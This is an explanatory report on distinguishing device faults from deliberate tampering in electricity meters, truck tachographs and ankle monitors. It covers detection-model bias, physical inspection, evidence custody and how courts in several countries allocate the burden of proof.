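The results for former customers are higher because somebody without a contract should not be using electricity at all, so there are fewer innocent explanations for consumption at that address.

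In Hangzhou, Hu and colleagues' program combined each customer's consumption with the temperature and the missing energy in the area. State Grid used it to find three thieves in 20 visits, after finding none with several earlier programs. But 20 visits are too few to estimate the long-term hit rate reliably, and the result is compatible with a rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%.

Countries are also hard to compare because their rates of theft differ. Coma-Puig and Carmona mention a Malaysian study in three cities where fraud affected an estimated 35% of customers. A utility there could match the hit rate of Naturgy's best campaigns with contract customers by choosing addresses at random.

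### Labels exist only where inspectors went

A classifier can learn only from inspected customers. Glauner and colleagues studied a Brazilian utility with 3.6 million customers and 820,000 inspection results. Those inspections covered only 620,000 customers, and the company had never inspected the other three million. The researchers measured how far the inspected customers differed from the rest, but they don't report a hit rate.

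They trained a second program to predict whether the company had inspected a customer. If the company had chosen customers at random, the program would do no better than chance and score about 0, while perfect predictions would score 1. Using only the customer's location, it scored 0.22, just above the 0.2 threshold earlier researchers had proposed for a serious difference. With all six characteristics, including meter type and customer type, it scored 0.27.

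The effect on the labels can be large. Suppose two districts have 10,000 customers each, and 2% of customers in both steal electricity. Inspectors visit 2,000 randomly chosen customers in the first district and find 40 thieves. They visit 200 in the second and find four. If the utility labels everyone else honest, theft appears to affect 0.4% of customers in the first district and 0.04% in the second. A program trained on these labels would predict ten times as much theft in the first district, although the only difference is the number of visits. The utility would then send more inspectors there, and the thieves they found would appear to confirm the prediction.

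Hu and colleagues studied 310,786 customers, including 4,501 whom inspectors had confirmed as thieves, and labelled the rest as honest. They argue that undetected thieves are very rare, but nobody can verify this from the records because most customers have no inspection result.

The Spanish system shows how such a bias can affect the scores. In one model for the region of Galicia, the customer's town was the most important input and no consumption input was among the important ones, although Coma-Puig and Carmona had wanted consumption to matter most. They had also included local income because they thought fraud might be more common in poorer places. A high score from such a model may reflect where a customer lives more than anything about their meter.

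Past offenders raise a similar problem. They frequently offended again, so Spanish technicians visited them often, and the labels contain too many of them. This helps to find repeat offenders but not new kinds of theft.

More data will not correct this if the utility keeps choosing customers to inspect the same way. Glauner and colleagues suggest that less data would be better if it were more representative. *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (2018) presents a method for reducing bias in existing data, but no calculation can replace inspections in a neighbourhood that has had none. Inspecting a small random sample every month would help, although most of those visits would find nothing and the utility would have to pay for them.

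### Innocent reasons for using less

Theft usually lowers the meter reading, so a sudden fall in recorded consumption looks suspicious. Naturgy used to send technicians to customers whose meters had recorded no consumption for several months, often without success. The company could not tell fraud from an empty house or a holiday home, and Spain has many of both. Endesa, the country's main utility, had the same experience, according to *Non-Technical Losses Reduction by Improving the Inspections Accuracy in a Power Utility*.

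Combining consumption with the energy balance can rule out some innocent explanations. The patterns below are illustrative.

| Cause | Effect on recorded consumption | Does energy go missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lives there | Falls to almost nothing at all hours | No |
| New solar panels | Falls in daylight, most in summer | No, if the utility counts the exports |
| One phase of a three-phase meter fails | Falls by a third at all hours if the load is evenly spread | Yes |
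| A customer diverts part of the supply | Depends on what the customer diverts | Yes |

An empty house or a solar roof reduces the energy a customer takes from the grid, so the transformer also supplies less and the balance still holds. A failed phase and a diversion both leave energy missing. A utility can therefore use the balance to rule out theft in the first two cases, but not to tell a failed phase from a diversion.

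Some thieves' recorded consumption does not fall. Hu and colleagues examined the three months before inspectors caught thieves in October, a period when the weather in Zhejiang cools and people use less air conditioning. Consumption fell for about 80% of honest customers but rose for nearly half of the thieves. Even while they were stealing, the thieves' recorded consumption was higher on average than that of honest customers. The researchers attribute this to heavy users having the most to gain from theft. A utility that looked only for falling consumption in those months would have flagged most honest customers and missed many of the thieves.

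Missing readings are ambiguous too. In one version of the Spanish system, several months without a reading raised a customer's score. Rahaman and Idris attribute gaps in meter data to sensor faults, communication failures or tampering, and they fill the gaps with estimates before training their program. This keeps the customer in the dataset, but it removes a gap that an investigator might want to explain.

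### Faulty and tampered meters in one class

Most of these systems don't try to separate faulty meters from tampered ones. Naturgy's system combines them, and *Detection of non-technical losses in smart meter data* aims to find unusual consumption "disregarding whether" the cause is a malfunction or fraud. This is reasonable for a utility that only wants to know where to send a technician, because either kind of meter needs attention.

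Jene-Vinuesa, Aragues-Penalba and Sumper (2024), in *Comprehensive Data-Driven Framework for Detecting and Classifying Non-Technical Distribution Losses*, used the size and duration of losses in the energy balance to sort real past cases of fraud into meter tampering and direct connections to the grid. Their program scored 0.859 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, but this sorting helps only once the utility knows that the cause is fraud. A review, *Anomaly Detection Techniques in Smart Grid Systems* (2023), cites a framework for "identifying energy theft and defective meters", but finding both kinds of meter is still easier than telling them apart.

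*Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes ordinary bad data as unintentional and temporary, and theft as following a strategy and lasting relatively long. This rule of thumb works for a brief communication error, but not for a failed phase, which can last until someone replaces the meter, or for the periodic interruptions that McGrath includes among the methods of theft.

Spanish technicians already record fraud and incidents separately, so a better approach might be to train a program on those two groups alone. A utility would need enough cases of each, and the program would learn any mistakes the technicians had made in telling them apart.

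Until someone shows that such a program works, a score is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose that among 1,000 customers, 20 have tampered with their meters and ten have faulty ones. A program flags 90% of both groups and 10% of the other 970 customers, that is, 18 tampered meters, nine faulty ones and 97 with nothing wrong. The probability of tampering rises from 2% for an average customer to about 15% for a flagged one. But the flagged customers have two tampered meters for every faulty one, the same ratio as before the program ran. If the utility already knows that a meter reads low, the flag doesn't help it tell tampering from a fault.

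If a score is high because consumption fell, it provides no evidence beyond the fall itself. If it is high because the customer committed fraud five years ago, it reflects that history as much as the meter's present state. Most programs also don't show how uncertain a result is. According to *Quantitative estimation and interpretation of non-technical loss severity in smart grids* (June 2026), they usually classify a customer only as normal or suspicious.

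Timing can provide evidence that the score lacks. McGrath proposes checking whether a customer's consumption changes after someone removes and reinstalls the meter. If the readings were normal until the removal and low from the hour of the reinstallation, a component probably didn't just happen to fail at that moment. But an innocent electrician may have damaged the meter, as in the first section's example.

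## Physical inspection and custody of the device

A log entry or a consumption score can justify an inspection, but an examiner usually has to see the device to find a cut cable or a burnt terminal. Such damage is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the device's electronics. But it can have an innocent cause, and it loses much of its value as evidence if nobody can say what happened to the device between the alert and the examination.

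### Seals on a tachograph

After checking a tachograph, the workshop puts marked seals on the vulnerable connections, such as the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox. The consolidated EU tachograph regulation (European Union, 2024) allows approved fitters, workshops and trained control officers to break a seal. A mechanic may also break one if a vehicle repair requires it. An approved fitter or workshop must then replace the seal within seven days, so a truck with a broken seal may be on the road lawfully.

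A mechanic who removes or breaks a tachograph seal must leave a written statement in the truck with the date, time and reason. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/548* (2017) covers this statement. Norway's road authority, Statens vegvesen, publishes a form titled *Written statement on the removal or breakage of a tachograph seal*, which has fields for the workshop's identification number, the responsible employee, the seal number and the signatures of the employee and the driver. An officer who doubts the explanation can therefore call the workshop and ask about the job. A missing statement is weak evidence of tampering, because the driver may have lost it.

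The number on a seal can be better evidence than its condition, because vibration can break a seal but can't change its number. If an unbroken seal has a different number from the one the workshop recorded, either somebody has replaced the seal or the workshop wrote the number down wrongly.

In its 2011 impact assessment, the European Commission found that tachograph seals were a poor indicator of manipulation. No European standard set a minimum quality, so seals varied widely between countries. Some were fragile and easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. A seal could therefore break without tampering, or be replaced with a fake afterwards to hide it. Many officers also didn't know which components were exempt from sealing, and the Commission had heard of people sealing exempt devices to avoid fines.

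According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS, workshops have had to use independently certified seals on smart tachographs since March 2022. The seals meet the European standard EN 16882 and carry a "T" logo. Workshops replace seals at least every two years, so the older, self-certified type should have disappeared from smart tachographs by early 2024. Analogue and first-generation digital tachographs are exempt.

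Better seals should break less often by accident and be harder to copy. But a seal can only show whether somebody opened the joint it closes, not whether they tampered with a cable a metre away.

### Searching the truck

The European Commission's *Directive 2009/4/EC* (2009) added a search for manipulation devices to roadside checks, "where appropriate" and with regard to safety. It also requires enforcement officers to have software that verifies the digital signature on downloaded data and produces a detailed speed profile before they inspect the equipment. A valid signature is evidence that nobody altered the data after the tachograph signed them, but the motion sensor's signal may already have been false.

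The directive doesn't specify what officers should compare the speed profile with, but the natural choice is independent evidence of where the truck was. In the trade magazine Transport Engineer, Tinham quotes Shaun McKeown, a police forensic vehicle examiner, as saying that officers link vehicle data to fuel tickets, port tickets and motorway cameras.

Suppose two cameras 60 km apart photograph a truck 45 minutes apart, which implies an average speed of 80 km/h. If the speed profile shows the truck standing still for 30 of those minutes, it would have had to cover the 60 km in the other 15, at 240 km/h. Unless a camera misread the number plate, the tachograph record is wrong. Either a failed sensor or a manipulation device could have caused the error, so officers still have to search the truck.

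McKeown also looks for wear that doesn't match the recorded mileage. If a truck comes in for its 50,000-mile service after actually driving 75,000 miles, a third of its driving is missing from the record. He advises workshops that notice such wear to print out the tachograph's events and faults. However, heavy loads and poor maintenance also wear parts out early, and a sensor with an intermittent fault leaves miles unrecorded.

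The tachograph's settings can reveal interference that leaves no physical mark. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) describes a Spanish case in which the records showed no speeding, but the settings differed from those recorded at the last official check. According to the police, the truck could reach 96.7 km/h, above the limit of 90. An authorised tachograph centre confirmed the tampering.

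A tachograph that shows 90 km/h at a true speed of 96.7 km/h is reading about 7% low. The difference of 6.7 km/h is below the 10 km/h threshold for a motion conflict, so even a smart tachograph might not have recorded an event. Tyres are unlikely to explain an error this large. If a tyre with a radius of 500 mm loses 15 mm of tread over its life, its circumference changes by only 3%. A workshop could have entered the wrong figure by mistake, though, so the record of the last calibration matters.

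Officers can also test the tachograph while the truck is moving. Vezess' *Nem akármit találtak a NAV-osok egy kamionban* (2026) describes a Hungarian case in which tax and customs officers searched an overweight truck and found an added cable and switch in a dashboard compartment. When they had the driver do a lap of the car park, the speedometer showed the true speed while the tachograph recorded rest. A fault could have caused the false record, and the switch might not have affected it, but the two findings together made a strong case for tampering. The haulage company paid a fine of 740,000 forints the same day.

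### One clean check in Liverpool

The British Upper Tribunal's decision in *Nicholas (t/a Wigan Container Services) v The Secretary Of State For Transport* [2015] UKUT 148 sets out the inspection step by step and shows why an examiner should not stop at the first clean result.

On 26 January 2012 at 11:55, port police in Liverpool stopped a truck driven by Roy Nicholas, who was banned from driving. They found a tachograph chart, the paper disc used in analogue units, with his daughter Louise's name on it. The chart showed no movement since 04:31, although the truck had just been driving towards the port exit. Stuart Clarke, a vehicle examiner, suspected that something was suppressing the signal to the tachograph.

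Clarke first checked the gearbox and found no evidence of a magnet. He then removed the housing around the speedometer and found an unauthorised wire. He traced it to a standard Scania switch in the instrument panel, which he identified as the speed limiter switch. When he asked Nicholas where the tachograph switch was, Nicholas pointed it out at once. Its wires led to a cut in the armoured cable. The switch let the driver interrupt the signal from the gearbox so that the tachograph recorded the truck as stationary.

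A clean gearbox check rules out only one method of interference, and only at the time of the check, since a driver can remove a magnet beforehand. Suppose an examiner thinks from the records that interference is 80% likely, and that a gearbox check would reveal a third of interference cases. After a clean check, the probability of interference is still (0.8 × ⅔) ÷ (0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2), or about 73%.

Clarke had less success with a second truck because he could not examine it straight away. Both trucks belonged to the business of Nicholas's son Ian, who refused Clarke's request to bring the keys to the second one that evening. Ian and Louise each visited the yard before Clarke examined the truck the next day. Clarke found its armoured cable cut in exactly the same place and repaired with insulating tape.

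Ian said that Louise had removed the charts and that they had since been stolen from his car. For the first truck, Clarke had compared the charts with the port police's timed records and found that the drivers had used the device many times. Without charts for the second truck, he could not establish whether anyone had used one on it.

An authorised centre then replaced the damaged cable. In April, the police had the second truck examined again, and this time the seals were intact and there was no sign of tampering. Because this examination came after the repair, it provides almost no evidence about the truck's condition in January.

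### When the inspector is part of the problem

Officers who suspect fraud often send the truck to an approved workshop for closer inspection. Some have little training in inspecting the tachograph themselves. According to the European Commission, initial training on digital tachographs ranged from five hours in Estonia to 100 in Slovakia.

Workshops also inspect every tachograph at least once every two years. They check that it works, that its seals are intact and that the tyres match its settings, and they look for manipulation devices or traces of them. The European Union requires an inspection report only if the workshop had to correct an irregularity, and the report need not be kept for more than two years. An investigator looking into a tachograph's earlier condition may therefore find no report.

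The workshop may also have reasons not to inspect a device too closely. The Commission warned that workshops can develop close commercial relationships with haulage companies, and that some haulage companies have their own workshops. The Commission estimated that about 30% of analogue workshops had been involved in fraud, and countries tried to exclude these when they approved workshops for digital tachographs. The estimate doesn't show how many workshops are corrupt today.

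Through corruption or carelessness, a workshop can put genuine, certified seals on a manipulated tachograph and record a normal calibration. The seals, the calibration record and the inspection result will then agree, but they should count as one piece of evidence because they have a common cause.

The regulation requires member states to prevent conflicts of interest and to audit workshops. Unannounced technical audits must cover at least 10% of workshops a year, so at that minimum a workshop would receive one every ten years on average. Audits of procedures must take place at least every two years, but can be done without a site visit.

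The Commission found that audits rarely catch fraud and that repeating a tachograph calibration works better. Dutch authorities did this at random by sending the nearest inspector to a workshop to request a second calibration immediately after the first. The truck has not been back on the road in between, so a large difference between the two results suggests that the workshop caused it.

### Examining an electricity meter

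CPAG's *Evidence of tampering*, a guide from a British anti-poverty charity, lists visible signs of interference with a meter, including cut or missing seals, a damaged casing and wires out of place. It warns advisers never to assume that an allegation is correct, because the supplier's experts "do not always get it right". Damage can be hard to see in a dark cupboard, so if the last meter reader reported none, that is weak evidence that the damage is recent.

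An accuracy test can show whether the meter measures correctly. The laboratory connects it and a reference meter to the same load and calculates the error:

e = (E_meter − E_reference) ÷ E_reference × 100%

Suppose a three-phase meter records 20 kWh when the reference meter records 30, an error of −33%. Testing the phases separately might show that two are accurate and the third records nothing. The laboratory would then have located the problem, but it would still need to open the meter to look for the cause, such as a burnt contact or a connection somebody has undone.

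A meter can also pass the laboratory test even though the customer's electricity use was under-recorded. If the current bypassed the meter through other wiring, the evidence is in the building. The technician needs to photograph the wiring before removing the meter, because removal disturbs the terminals and breaks any seals on them. The Dutch tests of irregular currents also showed that a meter that is accurate on a smooth load may be wrong with the appliances in a particular home.

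The customer may want to repeat the test for that reason. According to CPAG's *Inspection of meters*, British electricity suppliers must keep any meter they remove because of tampering until Ofgem, the energy regulator, says otherwise. CPAG tells customers facing legal action that they will need their own expert to inspect the meter, and advises them to check that the supplier still has it. This protection is valuable, but only to customers who know about it and can pay an expert.

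### Examining a strap and case

Published protocols for examining recovered ankle monitors are hard to find. The Illinois Office of Statewide Pretrial Services has a report form for a "Strap/Case Tamper" violation, with fields for the time of the alarm, the last known location, contact with the defendant and whether anyone recovered the device. The form has a space for comments but no field for the condition of the strap or the result of an examination. The office may record these elsewhere, but staff can complete the form even if no one has looked at the strap.

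A useful examination of an ankle monitor would start where the strap parted. A blade usually leaves a smooth surface, while pulling a strap apart tends to leave it stretched and ragged. A crack that grew over weeks may have dirt or wear on the part that opened first. If the strap looks intact, the examiner can test whether the conductor or optical fibre inside has broken.

The examiner next fits a new strap to the same case. If the false alert comes back, the old strap was probably not its only cause. The examiner also checks the case for tool marks and moisture, since a case sensor may react to a worn seal or a loose screw as well as to someone opening the case.

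Staff can easily spoil the evidence on an ankle monitor's strap. If an officer cuts the strap to remove the device, the examiner will find a clean cut whether or not the wearer made one. The officer should photograph the strap first, cut it well away from any existing damage and mark the new cut.

### Innocent causes of the same damage

The examples below are illustrative. The last column gives evidence that may help to separate the two causes, though none of it is conclusive.

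| What the examiner finds | Possible interference | Possible fault or accident | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tachograph seal | Somebody opened the connection | Vibration, or a repair | The written statement and the workshop's job record |
| Severed sensor cable | Somebody cut it | It rubbed against the chassis | Wear on the cable's cover and on nearby parts |
| Wrong tachograph settings | Somebody reprogrammed them | A workshop's typing error | Earlier calibrations, and other trucks from the same workshop |
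| Burnt meter terminal | Somebody disturbed the connection | A loose screw overheated | Who last worked on the meter, and when |
| Parted ankle strap | The wearer cut it | A crack, or an emergency removal | The broken surface, and medical records |

Examiners should look for added parts as well as damage, because a hidden switch wired to a cable has far fewer innocent explanations than a break in the cable, which can result from wear. Repairs are harder to interpret. The insulating tape on the second Liverpool truck showed that somebody had worked on the cable, but an examiner couldn't tell from the tape alone whether a driver had hidden a cut or a mechanic had made a poor repair.

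### What custody must record

The best official model is the standard form for officers who break a tachograph seal, which CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS reproduce. The officer must enter their name, authority and control card number, the date and time, the vehicle identification number, and the numbers of the old seal and any new one. The guidance recommends that the driver keep the original and the authority keep a copy, so both sides have the same record.

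The control card must also stay in the tachograph from the moment the officer removes the seal until the inspection ends. The device's record can then show when the officer was working on it, which helps to distinguish the inspection from earlier interference.

The form is less useful when the examination continues elsewhere. It has no field for who keeps the broken seal, and the officer can describe the seal's condition before it was broken only under "other remarks".

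Photographs taken before anyone touches the device should show it in place, including the seals, the wiring, the display and any damage. Without these photographs, the holder can plausibly say that the damage happened during removal or transport.

Every handover should be recorded with a name and a time, and the device should travel in a sealed, numbered bag. No later examination could fill the gap in custody on the night before Clarke examined the second truck in Liverpool, for example. A gap on the authority's side also causes difficulty, because the authority then can't rule out that somebody altered the device while it was responsible for it.

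Evidence can be lost if nobody copies the logs in time. The Illinois office's forms describe an ankle monitor that enters a sleep mode when its battery runs down and can shut down completely within about two weeks. Staff who leave a recovered device in a drawer may therefore lose any data that depend on the battery. With a tachograph, a two-hour drive to the workshop can overwrite the oldest two hours of detailed speed data. Opening the external satellite box erases its memory, so the examiner should download the data first.

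Tachograph downloads carry a digital signature, so either side can check them for later changes. If a device doesn't sign its downloads, the person who copies the data can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and give it to both sides immediately.

The first expert's tests can alter or destroy evidence that the other side needs to examine, so tests that leave the device unchanged, such as photographs and accuracy measurements, should come first. The other side should have the chance to attend before anyone cuts or dismantles a part. Once a supplier has taken a meter apart, it can no longer offer the customer a fair accuracy test, even if it keeps the meter for years. If an agency replaces the strap on a recovered ankle monitor, throws the old one away and reissues the device, the first wearer's expert cannot examine the original strap.

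## How courts and tribunals decide between fault and tampering

A court has to decide for one side even when the evidence doesn't settle whether a device failed or somebody interfered with it. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to convince the court. Some laws make the accuser prove tampering, some presume tampering unless the device's holder proves otherwise, and some give the holder duties that apply whatever the cause.

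Suppose a utility brings 90 cases over meters that record too little. Customers have tampered with 60 of the meters, and the other 30 are faulty. The utility can prove tampering in 40 of the 60 cases, and 20 of the 30 innocent customers can prove that their meter failed. Suppose also that the court never believes false evidence.

| Rule | Tamperers who lose | Innocent customers who lose |
|---|---|---|
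| The utility must prove tampering | 40 of 60 | None |
| The court presumes tampering from the low reading | 60 of 60 | 10 of 30 |
| Customers pay for all the electricity they used, whatever the cause | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30, but only for what they used |

Actual laws are rarely this simple. India's presumption, for example, applies only after the utility has proved more than a low reading.

### When the accuser must prove tampering

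In *Tenaga Nasional Berhad v Vision Craft Enterprise Sdn Bhd* (2025), Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the only electricity provider in Peninsular Malaysia, alleged that a customer had altered a meter's program. A lower court dismissed the claim. The Malaysian High Court held that an error in a meter does not by itself prove that the customer tampered with it. TNB also needed evidence of how the customer had done so.

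A court that follows this reasoning will sometimes reject a claim that is probably true. In the example above, there are two tampered meters for every faulty one, so there is about a 67% chance that a low reading is due to tampering, which seems to satisfy the balance of probabilities. But the ratio is the same for every customer with a low reading, so a court that relied on it would find against all of them, including the one-third whose meters had failed. A court avoids this by requiring evidence about the particular customer.

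The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat took a similar view in January 2026, in a dispute that began in 1995. LiveLaw's *Mere Possibility Of Meter Tampering Not Enough To Prove Electricity Theft* (2026) reports that the electricity board billed an ice factory 217,000 rupees for theft and later raised the bill to about a million rupees. The board's inspectors had found no tampering at the factory, but the board relied on a laboratory report that described a green foreign substance in the meter and a gap wide enough for a plastic strip.

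The court ruled that the gap in the meter did not establish theft, because it showed only that tampering was possible. The person who tested the meter never testified, so the factory's lawyers could not ask whether other meters of that type had the same gap. According to Supreme Today's *Unsubstantiated Allegations of Electricity Theft Do Not Validate Revised Bills* (2026), the board also failed to explain why its second bill was so much higher than the first. The factory got its money back with 12% interest.

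This rule makes sense because the utility has the laboratory, the consumption records and usually the meter, while an innocent customer may have only a denial to offer. The objection is that careful tampering leaves little evidence. If a customer removes a bypass before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors will have only the low readings, and other customers will pay for the loss.

Utilities can still win when they find physical evidence. In March 2026 a court in Klang, Malaysia, ordered a wood processing company to pay TNB 476,124.65 ringgit (RM). Free Malaysia Today's *Company ordered to pay TNB RM476,000 for meter tampering* (2026) reports that TNB's staff had found missing terminal seals and an additional circuit. The company blamed its lower consumption on the Covid-19 lockdown, but the judge rejected this because the losses had begun on 31 December 2019, before the lockdown, according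 to Bernama's *Wood Processing Company Ordered To Pay RM476,124 To TNB Over Meter Tampering* (2026).

Courts can also disagree about the same evidence. Two Malaysian courts found that Siah Fishery Seafood, a frozen food wholesaler, had installed a clamp inside its electricity meter. The meter had recorded only 7.16% of the electricity used, and the High Court judge considered an error that large deliberate, according to The Exchange Asia's *Wholesaler Ordered to Pay TNB RM440,000 Over Electricity Meter Tampering*. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal set both decisions aside and ordered the electricity utility, TNB, to refund RM236,057.60. Free Malaysia Today's *Court of Appeal orders TNB to refund RM236,000 to wholesaler* (2026) gives the result but not the reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted that there was a clamp, that the company was responsible, or something else.

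The size of an error can help rule out particular faults. A three-phase meter with an evenly spread load still records about 67% of consumption after one phase fails and 33% after two, so a reading of 7% needs another explanation. The size of the error can't show who was responsible, though.

### When the law presumes tampering

Under section 135 of India's Electricity Act 2003, anyone who dishonestly tampers with a meter to take electricity can go to prison for up to three years. The section also contains a presumption, quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *M/s. Himadri Steel Pvt.Ltd. versus Jharkhand Urja Vikas Nigam Limited* (2026). If the prosecution proves that "artificial means" or unauthorised means exist for the consumer to take electricity, the court presumes that the consumer dishonestly caused any such taking, unless the consumer proves otherwise.

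The presumption therefore covers who interfered and whether that person meant to deceive. The prosecution must still prove there was a means of taking electricity, such as a bypass.

The Supreme Court had already insisted on this in 2025, when it applied a similar presumption from an older Act. Verdictum's *Presumption Against Consumer Not Set In Motion* (2025) describes the case of Mahaveer, a steel company director. In 1993 officials noticed a 36.6% difference between the electricity supplied to the company's factories and the readings on their meters. They concluded that workers had slowed the meter with additional wires. The Bombay High Court sentenced Mahaveer to a year in prison.

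The Supreme Court acquitted him. Most of the prosecution's witnesses had relied on estimates or possibilities, and no investigator had tested whether anyone could have used the holes and wires to steal electricity. Nobody had testified that the meter box was free of holes when the utility installed it. The prosecution had therefore not proved artificial means, and the presumption did not apply.

Legislators can justify such a presumption on the ground that the holder knows more than the utility. A factory owner, for example, normally knows who works near the meter and who last repaired the wiring. If inspectors find a working bypass in a locked factory, it is reasonable to ask the owner to explain it.

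An innocent person may be unable to prove that they did not tamper with a meter. A new tenant can move into premises where the meter is already bypassed and not know the previous tenant's name. In an appeal before the Delhi High Court, counsel argued that the presumption also applies to whoever occupies the premises. The appellant, who lived in a jhuggi (a makeshift dwelling), argued that it was highly improbable that his home contained all the machinery on the inspectors' list, and that he had signed none of their reports. Someone in his position may have no leases, invoices or repair records to rebut the presumption.

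Himadri Steel won because the utility failed at the first step. The utility repaired the company's metering unit in June 2017 after a blast there, and inspectors returned in September. In their report, they described two holes in the meter chamber, a cover that opened very easily and a weld that would let somebody remove a seal without disturbing it. But according to the remarks at the end of the same report, there was no weld, the plastic seals were correct and nobody could open the door without opening a seal.

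The utility disconnected the company the next day and soon demanded 32.4 million rupees. In August 2026 the Supreme Court restored an earlier ruling against the demand. The court found no evidence of theft in the report and noted that the inspectors had seized nothing. It wrote that suspicion, "no matter how strong, cannot take the place of strict proof". Easy access to the meter did not prove dishonesty either.

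According to CPAG's *Examining the evidence and the law*, British law also treats possession of artificial means for altering a meter's registration as initial evidence that the holder caused the alteration. If investigators find no such means, a conviction is difficult, especially in a building with several households.

Denmark's Eastern High Court put the burden on the customer in a dispute over an unusually high reading. Plesner, the law firm that represented the utility, SEAS-NVE, describes the case in *Electricity meter functionality is the consumer's responsibility* (2016). When the utility removed the meter in April 2011, it showed about 110,000 kWh more than the customer had reported four and a half months earlier. The customer argued that the meter must have "run wild".

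Accredited laboratories examined the meter three times and found no defect. An expert testified that an intermittent error would have stopped or slowed the meter, not made it run too fast. The court ruled that a customer who disputes a reading must prove that the meter is defective.

The court found that the unreported consumption had built up over a decade, and the figures make this more plausible. If the customer had used 110,000 kWh in those 135 days, the average load would have been about 34 kW, far more than an ordinary home needs. But the utility had not checked the meter since 2001 and had based its bills on the customer's own reports or its own estimates. Spread over ten years, that amount is only about 30 kWh a day, which is believable for a large house.

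The burden of proof may not have decided the Danish case, because the court was satisfied that the reading was correct. It would have mattered much more if the utility had scrapped the meter, since the customer would have had to prove a defect in a device that no longer existed. A law that puts the burden on the customer should therefore also require the utility to keep the meter and let the customer test it.

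### Duties that apply whatever the cause

Article 37 of the European Union's tachograph regulation requires a faulty tachograph to be repaired and handwritten records to be kept in the meantime, which makes the cause of a breakdown less important. The driver must sign the handwritten record and identify themselves, so one person is responsible for its contents. An officer who finds a broken tachograph and no handwritten record can penalise the driver without proving why the device failed.

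A rule that drivers must record their hours by hand when the tachograph fails is cheap to enforce and encourages people to report faults early. It also makes a faked breakdown less useful, because the driver still has to account for the missing hours. However, a dishonest driver can write down false hours, and the authority then has to prove they are false without the tachograph's data. An honest driver who doesn't notice that the tachograph has stopped recording can also break the rule, so the penalty for a missing handwritten record should be lower than the penalty for falsification.

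*Commonwealth v. Thissell* (2010), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, involved a similar duty for the wearer of an ankle monitor. John Thissell was on probation after assaults on his wife. On 7 September 2007 the monitoring centre lost the signal from his ankle transmitter and rang him. He said he was at the beach and kept going in and out of the water. Staff told him not to submerge the transmitter, as they had after a swim the previous month. Less than two hours after the first alert that afternoon, they noted that the transmitter no longer seemed to work because of the salt water.

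The violation was Thissell's failure to follow the instruction, so the probation service did not have to prove that he had gone swimming to disable the device. If nobody had warned him, the loss of signal would have been much weaker evidence against him.

A duty to charge the device has the same advantage, and uncharged devices are a common reason for warrants in Massachusetts. But the duty is fair only if it is limited to what the wearer can control, and California's testers found batteries that died early. Suppose a device should run for 24 hours after two hours on the charger. If its log shows two hours of charging every night and a dead battery by noon, the wearer has done their part and the battery is defective. A condition to "keep the device charged" would still put this wearer in breach, while a condition to charge it for two hours a day and report any problem would not.

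Under electricity law, a customer can be required to pay for unrecorded electricity even if nobody is accused of tampering. In March 2026 another judge in Klang ordered a shop owner to pay for electricity her meter had failed to record. The Star's *Court orders shoplot owner to pay TNB RM26,146 for undercharged electricity* (2026) reports that he relied on the financial benefit she had received as the account holder. TNB had originally claimed RM61,310.05, more than twice what it won, so the amount can still be disputed when the duty to pay is settled.

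Customers who pay only for what they used are no worse off than if the meter had worked, although a large bill for past years can still be hard on someone who relied on the earlier bills. Section 126 of India's Electricity Act goes further. It lets the utility charge twice the normal tariff for "unauthorised use", which includes using electricity through a tampered meter, and the utility doesn't have to prove dishonesty. If the utility can't establish when the unauthorised use began, it can charge for the 12 months before the inspection.

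The Supreme Court of India describes section 126 as a civil remedy, but paying double is also much like paying a fine. To appeal, the customer must first deposit half the assessed amount, which would be about 16 million rupees on a demand as large as the one against Himadri Steel. A customer with a good defence might therefore be unable to afford an appeal.

### Who had access

Proof that somebody tampered with a device doesn't always show who did it. Zul Rafique & partners' *Case Update* (2015) describes a Malaysian dispute in which the electricity utility TNB required a customer to pay RM250,000 before it would reconnect the supply. The customer pointed out that the meter was locked and that TNB held the keys.

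Malaysia's Court of Appeal explained that, under section 38 of the Electricity Supply Act, the electricity utility TNB normally has to show only that the meter was tampered with, not that the customer did it. But this rule requires a written statement that meets conditions in the Act, and TNB had not complied with those conditions. It therefore had to prove that the customer was responsible and how much it had lost. The court dismissed TNB's appeal, leaving in place an order to return the money.

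The location of the interference also matters because it affects how many people could be responsible. In *Tenaga Nasional Berhad v Quah Lian Wua* (2025), TNB failed to prove its case after investigators found foreign wiring outside the premises. Far fewer people could have installed wiring inside a locked meter room than wiring within reach of a neighbour or passer-by.

The owner of a rented building can be liable to the utility for a manipulated meter and still fail to recover the money from the tenant. In *Liew Ah Hock v Tenaga Nasional Berhad* (2025), the utility, TNB, won RM60,778.45 from a property owner over a manipulated meter, and the owner obtained an order that the tenant reimburse him. The High Court set that order aside on the tenant's appeal.

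In Britain, CPAG advises customers to ask for evidence that they, rather than a landlord, neighbour or previous occupier, tampered with the meter. The supplier must also identify when the tampering took place. To convict several members of a household, a prosecutor needs evidence against each of them, including evidence that they agreed to obtain electricity without paying. But evidence that someone interfered with the meter while it was in the customer's custody is sometimes enough for a theft conviction.

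### Records from outside the device

A claim that a device malfunctioned is easier to judge if there is a separate record of the same journey. In *R & M Vehicles Limited* (Upper Tribunal, 2017), British examiners had intelligence that a company's drivers were tampering with tachographs. They compared the tachograph data and charts for the summer of 2013 with the company's vehicle tracking records and with data from number-plate cameras.

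The examiners found 5,542 km missing and 59 false tachograph records. At an average speed of 70 km/h, the missing distance equals about 79 hours of driving. The true figure was probably higher, because the false records likely hid further journeys.

Prosecutors charged three members of the family that ran the company and eight drivers. All but two of the drivers pleaded not guilty, arguing that both the tracking and the camera records were unreliable. Graham Holgate, a director, stood trial first. The judge accepted the records and convicted him of five offences. The others who had pleaded not guilty then admitted some of the charges.

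The tachographs could be right only if an unlikely set of errors had made the other records wrong. The company had bought its tracking system for its own use, so it could not plausibly claim that the authorities had designed it to catch its drivers. The roadside cameras worked independently of that system. A camera might misread a plate, or a tracker might place a truck on the wrong road, but isolated errors like these would not explain a pattern of missing journeys across a fleet.

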